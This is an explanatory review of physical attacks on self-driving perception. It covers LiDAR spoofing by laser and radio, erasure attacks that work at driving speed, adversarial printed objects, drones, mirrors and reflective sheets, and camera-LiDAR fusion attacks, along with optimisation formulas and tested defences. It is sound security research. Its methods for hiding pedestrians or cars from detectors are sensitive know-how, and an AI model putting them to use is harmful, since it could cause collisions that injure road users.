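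The attack copies the visible part of a hidden or distant car. Sun and colleagues took 100 of these point patterns from KITTI, made 100 more by simulating laser scans of a 3D car model, and inserted them into about 15,000 KITTI scans. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, which works on individual points rather than cells. One 38-point pattern fooled all three. By contrast, 20 patterns from the optimised 2019 attack fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled either of the other two.

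Almost all of this work was digital. The team reliably created up to 200 points on a real VLP-16, but made only preliminary attempts to reproduce the car patterns with the laser. It also proposed software that checks whether there is a reason for a car's missing points.

### From 10 points to 16,000

Later attackers had less need for such weaknesses. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues created more than 6,000 false points on a VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024). That was enough to draw the complete outline of a car or a person. Each point landed about 10 centimetres from its intended place, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans.

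A year earlier, Jin and colleagues had published PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack that can create or hide objects. Sato and colleagues put its limit at 4,200 points. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a test in which the attacker's vehicle and the target moved at similar speeds. This makes aiming easier because the target hardly moves relative to the attacker.

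Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, presented at NDSS in 2025, used radio-frequency interference instead of light. Wiring inside the LiDAR can act as an unintended antenna, so a suitable signal adds a false voltage to the circuit that measures echoes. By shaping the signal, the team created over 16,000 points on a VLP-16. That is roughly twice the 7,950 that Sato and colleagues reached outdoors with a laser, though the comparison is rough because a sensor that spins more slowly takes more measurements per scan. *PhantomLiDAR* claims five times as many points as the best laser attack, but it uses a laser result of under 3,000 for that comparison.

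| Year | Attack | Signal | Most false points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shin and colleagues | Laser | 10 |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues | Laser | 100 (60 reliably) |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | Laser | 200 |
| 2023 | PLA-LiDAR | Laser | 4,200 |
| 2024 | Sato and colleagues | Laser | 7,950 |
| 2025 | Jin and colleagues | Radio-frequency | over 16,000 |

PhantomLiDAR can also interfere with the monitors that check a LiDAR's temperature, power supply and motor. This can make a working sensor appear faulty, and the LiDAR may then discard its readings or shut down. Across tests on five commercial LiDARs, Jin and colleagues shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres, erased points, and switched some sensors off until someone restarted them by hand. They hid an object from 5 metres away, a much shorter range than laser attacks have since reached.

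### Sensors with unpredictable pulses

The large counts in the table come mainly from the VLP-16, which went on sale in 2016. Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and reported full measurements for seven. The VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a chosen pattern. The larger VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and a single attack beam hits both receivers, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance.

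Most of the newer sensors resisted because they use timing randomisation, which varies the gap between pulses so that an attacker cannot predict the next one. Each nanosecond of error in the attacker's guess shifts the false point by 15 centimetres. The Hesai XT32 uses pulse fingerprinting instead. It sends two pulses for each measurement, apparently with a varying gap between them, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and the added security was a side effect.

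| Sensor | Obstacle to the attacker | False points added | Real points erased without synchronising |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523, in a chosen pattern | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | 9,711, in pairs | 8,778 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203, scattered | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182, scattered | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Timing randomisation | 321, scattered | about 206,000 |
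| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28, scattered | 28 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113, scattered | 113 |

The team had no laser that matched the OS1-32's unusual wavelength. This may be why the sensor's numbers are low and it looks like the safest one here.

Sato and colleagues simulated the measured errors on KITTI scans to test how scattered points affect detectors. Against five detectors trained on KITTI, injecting a car succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without randomisation, but only 16% to 34% of the time on average with it. The real benefit may be smaller, because they seem not to have divided by two when converting timing errors into distances, which would have made the simulated points twice as scattered as they should have been.

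The detector's training data mattered at least as much as the sensor. With randomisation, the attack succeeded on average 10% of the time against Apollo's version of PointPillars and 16% against one trained on Waymo data, but every time against one trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes version detects a car even when only 10 of the car's points remain, so a few false points in roughly the right place are enough to make it detect a car that isn't there. The same sensitivity makes real cars harder to hide from it than from the Waymo and Apollo versions.

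Fingerprinting had little effect on phantoms for the same reason. About 100 false points still got through on the XT32, and in simulation fingerprinting lowered the injection success rate by only 3% on average. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a LiDAR splits its power among $N$ pulses, its range falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the original, so four pulses per measurement would halve the range.

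### Erasing objects without knowing the timing

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding a real object as more dangerous than adding a false one because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Early attempts to hide objects were weak. In 2017, Shin and colleagues dazzled a LiDAR with a strong continuous beam, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide for less than four seconds.

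Cao and other researchers published the physical removal attack in 2023. Many LiDARs discard readings from very close range as unreliable. The attack uses synchronised pulses to move an object's points into this range, so the sensor deletes them. It could remove about 4,000 points, more than enough to hide a pedestrian. But it depends on predictable timing, so it doesn't work on the newer sensors. The XT32 also doesn't discard close readings.

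Sato and colleagues' high-frequency removal (HFR) attack avoids the timing problem by sending pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so a false pulse arrives soon after the sensor starts each measurement. If the false pulses are a time $T$ apart, the first one arrives at a random moment between 0 and $T$, and the point appears at a random distance between 0 and $cT/2$. The attacker can't choose where the points go, but can still hide a car by scattering its points so that they no longer form the shape of a car.

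HFR worked against sensors with timing randomisation, as the last column of the table shows. In an outdoor test, the PointPillars model from Apollo detected none of the five real, stationary cars in front of the sensor for more than ten seconds. Fingerprinting resisted the attack better because most of the false pulses lacked the right gap. In simulated drives at 40 km/h towards a stopped car, a vehicle with a Helios sensor crashed in all ten trials if the attack began at least 17 metres away, while a vehicle with the XT32 never crashed.

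### At 60 km/h

Before Sato's group presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at NDSS in 2025, nobody had made these attacks work on a car at normal driving speed. The best earlier attempt had reached 5 km/h at a range of 10 metres. The group built a roadside device that finds the LiDAR by its infrared light and turns to follow it.

The new version of the attack, A-HFR, also gets past fingerprinting. If false pulses come close enough together, some will match the required gap by chance, but firing that fast overheats the laser. A-HFR therefore fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide, and lets the laser cool the rest of the time. On stationary sensors, it erased 96% of the points in a 20-degree slice of the view of the XT32, which had prevented every simulated crash a year earlier, and the detector missed a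 parked car 98% of the time. The attack weakened as the slice widened, and at 60 degrees it erased only 38% of the points.

For the moving tests, a human drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road, past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The attack began from up to 110 metres away. Sato and colleagues made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less effective. The table gives their success rates at 60 km/h. It also shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack, calculated from their reported detection rates.

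| Distance to pedestrian | HFR success (Horizon) | Missed without attack | A-HFR success (AT128, fingerprinting) | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

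Between 10 and 40 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the HFR attack and nearly always missed them with it. Sato and colleagues stress that the attack kept working down to 20 metres, the braking distance at 60 km/h. That figure excludes the distance the car travels before braking begins, almost 17 metres for each second of reaction time.

The evidence against fingerprinting is much weaker at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Within 10 metres, it did better under attack than without. A-HFR clearly worked at 50 metres and beyond, but the tests are largely inconclusive below 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker performance at close range to their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light, so the attack didn't fire during that scan. They expect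 better equipment to fix this but haven't shown that it does.

The team could also add false objects to a moving car's scans, but only on an older sensor with predictable timing, the VLP-32c. At 60 km/h, they added a false wall of about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away and 250 points at 50 to 60 metres.

A human drove in all of these runs. Software drove only in a separate test, on a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and the open-source system Autoware.ai. Normally, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car in runs at up to 5 km/h, and stopped for a nonexistent wall in runs at up to 15 km/h. Its LiDAR software found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, a simpler method than the neural networks in the other tests.

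Other conditions also favoured the attackers. The road was straight and flat, they knew the height of the LiDAR, and their device could turn only from side to side. Sato and colleagues did not test Waymo's robotaxis, which use the company's own LiDARs and may have undisclosed protections. They warned several companies before publishing.

### Work in 2026

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) calls HFR one of the most effective spoofing attacks and argues that earlier countermeasures cannot reliably prevent missed pedestrians. Once the false pulses scatter the points, the point cloud contains almost no information that software could use to rebuild the scene. The paper therefore tries to recover the true echoes from the full light signal that the sensor receives, before the LiDAR reduces it to points.

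Spoofing can also corrupt a car's estimate of its position. Many vehicles estimate how they have moved by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones, and false points can spoil the match. Such attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where real walls and corners provide plenty to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them work more often in these places by coordinating how the false points changed from scan to scan. The paper also presents a practical check that compares the LiDAR's estimate of the car's motion with one from inertial sensors. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so a laser cannot spoof them. The check detected the attack and reduced the error in position.

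## How can a physical object hide itself or a car from LiDAR?

Laser spoofing needs a transmitter that finds and follows the car. An attacker can mislead the LiDAR without a transmitter by using an object whose shape, position or surface makes the sensor's own pulses produce a misleading scan. Those pulses have the right timing and fingerprint, so the protections that make newer sensors harder to spoof don't help.

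### From a mesh to a lower score

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced a method called LiDAR-Adv, and most later work follows the same steps. It starts from a mesh, here a simple box, and simulates where the laser beams would hit it. For a beam that leaves the sensor in direction $r_i$, the resulting point is

$$p_i = t_i\, r_i, \qquad t_i = \min\{\,t > 0 : t\, r_i \text{ lies on the surface}\,\}$$

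The minimum is there because a beam stops at the first surface it meets. Cao and colleagues took the beam directions from a real street scan, added the object's points to that scan, and deleted the background points the object would have blocked.

The next step is to work out how the detector's confidence $C$ depends on the position $v$ of each corner of the mesh. Moving a corner tilts the triangles around it, which slides some points along their beams and so changes the detector's input. The chain rule combines these effects:

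$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial v} = \sum_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial v}$$

Many small steps against this gradient lower the confidence. A penalty for moving neighbouring corners in different directions keeps the surface smooth enough to print.

Apollo breaks this chain because the number of points in each cell changes in whole steps. LiDAR-Adv uses a soft count that shares each point among the surrounding cells. Along one axis, a point three tenths of the way from the centre of cell A to the centre of cell B counts as 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, so any small movement changes both numbers. The soft counts differ slightly from Apollo's real ones, so an object that fools the approximation may not fool Apollo itself. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem with a sharper version of the soft-count formula.

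In simulation, LiDAR-Adv hid objects 50 centimetres wide from Apollo 2.0 in 32 of 45 placements (71%). The rate fell to 51% for objects 75 centimetres wide. A black-box search had success rates of 62% and 36% for the same two sizes.

For a physical test, the team optimised one object for many positions and angles at once, as in expectation over transformation, and 3D-printed it at full size. When a car with a LiDAR drove past, Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans. It detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18 scans. The difference is large, but it comes from one printed object and apparently one drive past each item, and Apollo missed even the plain box in a third of its scans.

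### How a load on the roof can hide a whole car

*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren et al., 2020) describes an object that sits on a car's roof and hides both itself and the car. LiDAR-Adv had been tuned to a few scenes, whereas Tu and colleagues optimised a single shape across thousands of cars in KITTI and tested it on about 6,500 others. In simulation, it hid the car 77% of the time from PIXOR, a detector that uses a top-down view. A shape made for a variant of PIXOR succeeded 81% of the time.

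A roof load can hide a car even though the car's own points are still in the scan, because a detector computes a score from the combined pattern of points in an area instead of identifying parts such as wheels and doors separately. Tu and colleagues only added points. In a view from above, a roof load falls into the same ground squares as the car beneath it, so the extra points alter the features that would otherwise have produced a high score.

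Cars with roof loads are also rare in the training data. Tu and colleagues retrained the PIXOR detector on scans with random shapes on car roofs, then optimised a new object against the retrained model. The new object hid the car only 14% of the time, which suggests that the lack of such training examples was a large part of the problem.

The attack has to suppress more than one box. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each car, and if the attacker lowers only the best score, the second-best box takes its place. Tu and colleagues therefore minimised a sum over every candidate box $y$ that had a score $s$ above 0.1 and overlapped the car's true box $y^*$ by more than 0.1:

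$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{y,\,s} -\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1 - s)$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the sum. If its score falls to 0.3, it adds only 0.29. Boxes that match the car closely have the most weight, so the optimisation prioritises lowering their scores.

The attack succeeded 58% of the time against PointPillars but only 32% against PointRCNN. PointRCNN proposes a box from every point, which helps explain the difference. A nearby car returns so many points that the attack can't suppress all of its boxes, so success against PointRCNN was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance as the points thinned out. An object made for PointPillars hid cars from PIXOR 55% of the time, but one made for PIXOR hid them from PointPillars only 8% of the time.

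These rates use a generous definition of "hidden". Tu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes exceeded 0.7. If a box of the right size sits 75 centimetres too far forward on a four-metre car, the overlap is 0.68 and the car counts as hidden. They also found a significant drop in detection across a range of overlap thresholds, so displaced boxes probably don't explain all of the hidden cars.

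Ordinary cargo on the roof sometimes hid the car without any optimisation. A couch hid it from PIXOR 23% of the time, and a canoe 27%. Tu and colleagues then optimised each object by rotating it, shifting it by up to 10 centimetres and moving its surface by up to 3 centimetres. The couch's rate rose to 69% and the canoe's to 60%, while a chair reached only 23%. The team simulated all of this on recorded scans and built no physical object.

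### Placement instead of shape

A specially shaped object has to be made accurately and put in the right spot. In November 2021, Zhu, Miao and colleagues investigated in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* whether an object of any shape might work if put in the right spot. They looked for places near a car where a few extra points of any kind would make the detector miss it. These places tend to be around the car's edges, where added points distort its outline.

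Their search needs only the detector's outputs. It tries many random sets of locations above the car, keeps the set that lowers the detector's confidence most, and then picks the few locations in that set that contribute most. On 200 KITTI scans, this hid the target car from PIXOR 93% of the time. More than half of the successful cases needed at most two locations. The success rate was 74% against PointPillars and 71% against VoxelNet. In the PIXOR tests, however, a car counted as hidden once its confidence fell below 0.7, which is a high threshold for a detection.

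In a real-world test, the team hovered two small drones near a car, and each drone added only three to five points to the scan. As a second car approached from 30 metres to 5 metres at walking pace, PIXOR missed the target in 88.5% of 801 scans. The miss rate was near 100% at the far end and about 80% within 10 metres. Zhu and colleagues had scanned the same car in the same surroundings beforehand to find where to hover the drones, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar car.

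They also tested Tu and colleagues' roof object, which succeeded 77% of the time in its intended position and 43% when moved 15 centimetres. The success rate of their own attack barely changed when they moved its points by the same distance. The drop for the roof object isn't surprising, because Tu and colleagues had optimised it for a fixed position.

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combined shape and placement. The printed object was kept within 20 centimetres of the target and had less than 0.1% of the target's volume. For a car, that is about the size of a bucket. The paper reports success rates of up to 90% and effective attacks in physical tests indoors and outdoors.

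Pedestrians can disappear in a similar way. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a program that turns a short description, such as a person holding an umbrella, into a 3D figure and simulates a LiDAR scan of it. The program then adjusts the verb, the object and the pose to lower a detector's confidence. To make the results reproducible in real life, the team restricted the program to combinations of 13 real objects. In outdoor tests with a parked 128-beam LiDAR, six detectors missed the person carrying the objects 82% to 91% of the time. With 32 beams, the rates were 91% to 96%. The team counted a miss only if no detection box overlapped the person by 0.1 or more.

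Most of this effect doesn't depend on optimisation. Across the six detectors, randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 88% for optimised ones. In simulation, covering a pedestrian's torso with a block succeeded 80% of the time. These detectors may just be bad at recognising people who carry bulky things, which would matter even without an attacker.

### Mirrors and missing echoes

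LiDAR relies on rough surfaces, which scatter light in all directions and so send some of it back. A mirror sends the light off in one direction instead. If the light never returns, the scan has a gap. If it hits something else and comes back by way of the mirror, the LiDAR records the total distance as though the beam had gone straight:

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{LiDAR to mirror}} + d_{\text{mirror to object}}$$

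If a LiDAR beam hits a mirror 5 metres away and reflects onto a wall 7 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a point 12 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used both effects. They hid a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary car by standing a mirror in front of the cone, which vanished from the scan at all four mirror angles they tried. A board would also have blocked the view of the cone, but the LiDAR would have detected the board. The mirror instead reflected the beams down to the road. Because the reflection of a flat road in an upright mirror is also a flat road, the software interpreted the returning light as more road and marked the cone's position as free space.

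Yahia and colleagues also used mirrors to create a phantom object. The driving software Autoware labelled it a vehicle, with confidence that rose from 65% to 74% as the mirrored area grew. In a real test at 8 km/h, a car controlled by Autoware stopped for it. They did not run the cone test with Autoware driving, so the evidence for the hiding attack comes only from the perception stage.

A gap in the scan can create a phantom too. A real object stops the laser beams from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves an empty "shadow" there, and detectors can learn to associate that shadow with a car. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) imitated this shadow by laying a flat reflective sheet on the road. The sheet removed nearly all the points from the area it covered on each of five LiDARs.

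KITTI's labels help explain why this works. Kobayashi and colleagues found that 332 of the dataset's 28,242 labelled cars contain no LiDAR points, and about 10% contain ten or fewer. Annotators had used the camera images to mark hidden cars, so a detector trained on these labels is sometimes rewarded for predicting a car where the point cloud is empty.

In simulation, PointPillars detected a phantom car almost every time at distances of 11 to 21 metres. With a real sheet, it did so in 100% of scans at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres. The attack never worked on PointRCNN, which builds its boxes from points it has classified as part of an object and so ignores empty ground. The attack's range also varied between sensors, because a gap stands out only where the beams hit the road at a suitable spacing. The main tests used models trained on KITTI, and the attack may be weaker on models trained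 with other labelling rules.

### One method, several results

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this research is hard to reproduce because hardware differs and few teams share their code. The paper doesn't measure how often replications fail, but reports on Tu and colleagues' method support its argument. Against PointRCNN, Tu and colleagues reported 32% success on KITTI, while Li and colleagues got 79% when they reimplemented the method in a simulator for their work on pedestrians. Papers also disagree about the object's size. Zhu and colleagues give its width as 0.7 metres, but Cheng and colleagues treat 0.7 metres as its radius, which matches the original formula and makes the object twice as wide.

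Cheng and colleagues proposed a common protocol and released code for it. Researchers optimise an object on one set of scans, test it on another, and then test it in a simulator. They report the attack's success as the share of the detector's average precision that it destroys, where average precision combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. If $p_o$ is the precision without the object and $p_a$ the precision with it, then

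$$\text{success} = \frac{p_o - p_a}{p_o}$$

A drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25% success, so these figures aren't comparable with the share of cars hidden.

The team put objects on car roofs in KITTI scans and tested five detectors. The damage depended most on the detector. Their best object reduced the precision of PointPillars by 44% and that of SECOND, another cell-based detector, by 17%. Larger starting shapes did more damage, and objects with a larger footprint from above transferred better to other detectors. The loss function also mattered for some models. On PointPillars, attacking the box's class score instead of its position raised the damage from about 16% to 25%, measured in bird's-eye view.

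The measured damage was usually much greater in full 3D than in a view from above, probably because the roof object often makes the detector misjudge the car's height. That error reduces the 3D overlap between the predicted and actual boxes, even though the detector has still found the car.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a plain sphere, a comparison that most earlier studies did not seriously make. On KITTI, the sphere alone reduced PointPillars' 3D precision by 26%. In a simulator, it harmed three of the five detectors about as much as the optimised objects did. Optimisation clearly helped against PointRCNN, and against PointPillars in simulated traffic. In a scene where a car cuts into the lane, PointPillars' precision was 0.61 with no object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the best optimised shape.

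Finally, the team printed an object and showed that it worked on a small car in front of a real LiDAR. They give no success rate, so their study doesn't reveal how much an attack loses between simulation and sensor. Other studies allow a rough comparison:

| Study | Target and detector | Simulated or recorded scans | Real LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | Printed object, Apollo 2.0 | 91–96% at new distances | Missed in 36 of 36 scans |
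| Tu and colleagues, 2020 | Car with roof object, PIXOR | 77% | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | Car near placed objects, PIXOR | 93% | 88.5% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025 | Phantom car, PointPillars | About 100% at 11–21 m | 98–100% at 10–15 m |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Pedestrian with objects, PointRCNN | 95% | 85% |

The losses are at most about ten percentage points, but the real tests were small and took place at sites the researchers had chosen and prepared. The simulations also leave out the brightness of each echo, which a real sensor records. Tu and colleagues attacked versions of the detectors that ignore brightness, and Cheng and colleagues set it to zero throughout. Many detectors use brightness, and a printed plastic shape may reflect laser light quite differently from a car's paint.

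## Can one attack deceive camera and LiDAR together?

An object that a LiDAR detector misses may still be obvious in the camera image, so a car with both sensors has a second chance to notice it. To prevent this, an attacker has to mislead both sensors about the object at the same time.

One option is to attack each sensor separately but at the same time. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes how projected infrared light can make a camera model detect an object that people nearby can't see. A spoofing signal could add LiDAR points in the same place. Khan and colleagues imitated this combination by pasting a pedestrian into a KITTI image and adding matching points to the scan. A detector identified the phantom pedestrian with a score of 0.74, but they used no attack hardware and show only one result. Only seven of the 48 studies in their review attack fusion systems, and some of those seven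 manipulate a single sensor. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of such studies to the difficulty of synchronising two attacks, the cost of the equipment and the secrecy of commercial fusion software.

Using a single object to deceive both sensors avoids the synchronisation problem. In 2021, Cao and colleagues published MSF-ADV (MSF for multi-sensor fusion), a method that alters the shape of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone. A dent in the cone changes where the laser beams land and how the cone's outline and shading look in the camera image. Both effects come from the same surface, so they stay consistent as the car approaches. The team left the colour unchanged because an odd pattern would attract attention and be hard to print accurately.

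### What the attack minimises

MSF-ADV starts from the mesh $S$ of a normal object and moves its corners to produce an altered object $S^a$:

$$\min_{S^a}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\, L_r(S^a, S)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert S^a - S \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The loss $L_a$ measures how confidently the car's models detect the object. The term $L_r$ penalises a rough surface and any shape that sinks below the road, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the farthest a corner may move along any one axis. Each $t$ rotates the object slightly and shifts it along the road. Averaging over many of these transformations gives a shape that works from many positions, as in expectation over transformation.

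For rule-based fusion, $L_a$ is the sum of the LiDAR and camera models' confidences and doesn't include the fusion rules. The attacker doesn't need to know those rules, because no rule for merging detections can recover an object that neither model reports. Having to fool both models is also the hardest case for the attacker, since some rules drop any object that only one model reports.

### Simulating both sensors

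To lower $L_a$, the attack uses two simulated sensors to calculate how moving each corner of the object would change both confidence scores. One casts LiDAR beams at the object and adds the resulting points to a real scan. The other draws the object into the photograph taken at the same moment. A calibration matrix, which records where the camera sits relative to the LiDAR, puts the object in the same place in the scan and the photograph.

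Both simulations have to be differentiable, which means that moving a corner slightly must change the output slightly, by an amount the computer can calculate. Ordinary computer graphics fails this condition because a pixel at the edge of the cone shows either cone or road, and it switches abruptly when the edge crosses it. Cao and colleagues used an existing renderer that treats the switch as gradual when it computes gradients.

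The LiDAR models then pose the same problem that LiDAR-Adv faced with Apollo. They summarise the points in each cell by their number, average and maximum height, and brightness, all of which depend on whether a point falls inside the cell. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the cell boundary, so it cannot guide the search.

### Soft cell membership

MSF-ADV uses soft counts, as LiDAR-Adv did, and shares each point among the eight cells whose centres surround it. If cells are one unit wide, the point's weight in a given cell is

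$$w = (1 - d_x)(1 - d_y)(1 - d_z)$$

In the simplest version, called trilinear interpolation, $d_x$ is the distance along the $x$ axis between the point and the cell's centre, and likewise for $y$ and $z$.

The paper's example is a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1). It lies in the cell centred on (1, 1, 0), at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre along the three axes. Its weight there is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the other 0.496 goes to the seven neighbouring cells. The weights now change smoothly as the point moves, but they are badly wrong, because nearly half of the point's weight goes to cells it isn't in.

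Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the plain distance with a steep S-shaped curve:

$$d_x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\mu\left(|x - x_c| - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_c$ is the $x$ coordinate of the cell's centre. The curve stays near 0 while the point is inside the cell, rises quickly at the boundary, and stays near 1 outside. The constant $\mu$ sets how steep the rise is. With an illustrative $\mu$ of 10, the point's weight in its true cell is about 0.98:

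| Axis | Distance from centre | Factor, trilinear | Factor, tanh with μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.982 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.000 |
| Product | | 0.504 | 0.979 |

The team set $\mu$ to 100, which brings the weight to 1.0 in this example. In a check on 20 scenes, the attack succeeded every time with $\mu$ at 100, 75% of the time at 10 and 60% at 1,000. The likely reason is that a gentle curve (low $\mu$) gives inaccurate counts, while a very steep one (high $\mu$) is flat except right beside the boundary, so few points contribute any gradient.

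The point weights determine each cell's summaries. The point count is the sum of the weights in that cell, and the average height is the sum of each point's weight times its height, divided by that count. The method can be used against many detectors because most of them build their input from the same few summaries.

### Results on recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues attacked models from Apollo and Autoware.AI, which both use rule-based fusion. They paired two of Apollo's LiDAR models with two camera models, one from Apollo and YOLOv3, a general image detector that Autoware.AI includes. For each type of object, they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the models always detected the unaltered version. They placed the object 7 metres ahead, the braking distance at 40 km/h, and counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and LiDAR models missed the object.

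| LiDAR model | Camera model | Cone or bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% (cone) | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | 100% (bench) | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% (cone) | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | 100% (bench) | 97% |

The toy car, which is large enough for a child to sit in, was the hardest to hide from the models, probably because their training data included so many cars.

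Each corner could move up to 2 centimetres along each of the three axes, or 6 centimetres when the three are added together. The average by this measure was between 5.6 and 6 centimetres, so the optimisation moved nearly all the corners to the limit. With a limit of 1 centimetre, the cone still went undetected in 93% of scenes, and with half a centimetre in 76%. The smallest of these changes may not work outside simulation, since a real LiDAR's distance error is often larger than half a centimetre.

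Any damage to a cone might make it hard to recognise, so the team also tested two simpler ways of changing its shape. Random noise that moved the corners about as far on average as MSF-ADV did hid the cone in 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which builds new shapes from the most successful earlier ones without using gradients, hid it in 9% after trying 2,000 shapes per scene. MSF-ADV needed 133 steps to lower the loss as far as the genetic algorithm did in 2,000. But the genetic algorithm had moved the corners little more than half as far by then, so its result shows that this kind of search is slow, but not whether it would eventually succeed.

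The cone also worked from other positions. Its success rate averaged about 96% at distances of 5 to 35 metres and up to 10 centimetres either side of the lane's centre. When the optimisation didn't average over positions, the rate was about 80%.

An object made for one pair of models fooled another pair about 75% of the time on average. However, the four pairs combine only four models, so two thirds of the possible transfers are between pairs that share a model. The rate against a completely unfamiliar system could be much lower.

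The team also asked 105 people whether a cone drawn into a street photograph was a valid traffic cone. About 60% said yes for both the plain and the adversarial version, and participants picked the adversarial one as the oddest shape less often than any other. But about 40% rejected even the plain cone, perhaps because it looked pasted in, so this is a weak test of what a driver would notice on a real road.

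### Printed objects and simulated drives

Cao and colleagues tested printed objects in two ways, but neither test was a full version of the attack. Early in the project, they drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around a printed cube 75 centimetres wide. Apollo 2.5's LiDAR model detected the adversarial cube in only 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain cube. This is good evidence that the altered shape still works when printed and scanned by a real LiDAR. However, it doesn't show whether the object also fools the camera, and the frames come from a few drives past one object, so they are far from 108 independent trials.

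After losing access to the car, the team moved to a miniature road in the laboratory, with a printed cone about one seventh of full size. They photographed and scanned it with a real camera and LiDAR, then enlarged the point cloud to full scale. The Apollo 5.5 models detected the plain cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both missed the adversarial cone at 18 of the same 20.

These positions correspond to a distance of 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. The team chose them because the models detected the plain cone best there, which makes the comparison fair. But a car at 40 km/h needs 7 metres to brake, so the miniature test doesn't cover distances at which the car could detect the cone and still stop in time.

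They tested the effect on driving in a simulator, with Apollo 5.0 controlling a car at 30 km/h on a single-lane road. The car hit an adversarial cone reused from the KITTI tests in all 100 runs, because both the camera and LiDAR models missed it in every frame. With a normal cone, the car stopped in all 100 runs. The runs differed only through small random variations in the simulation and in message timing, so they show that the failure is repeatable on that road, but not how often it would occur on others. They also don't show how well simulated collisions predict real ones.

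### The defences they tried

The simplest defences clean up the sensor data before it reaches the models. Cao and colleagues tried four: reducing the precision of the numbers, replacing each value with the median of its neighbours, compressing the image as a JPEG, and passing the data through a network trained to reconstruct normal inputs. Median smoothing worked best, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the plain cone any harder to detect. Heavier processing eventually helped the attacker because the models began to miss even normal objects.

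They also retrained YOLOv3 with adversarial benches among its examples, but the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. They couldn't do the same for Apollo's models because Baidu had not released the training data. With a form of adversarial training that generates new attacks during training, the success rate was 95%. The team used two-step attacks for this because stronger ones would have taken too long to compute, and suspects that they were too weak to make the model much more robust.

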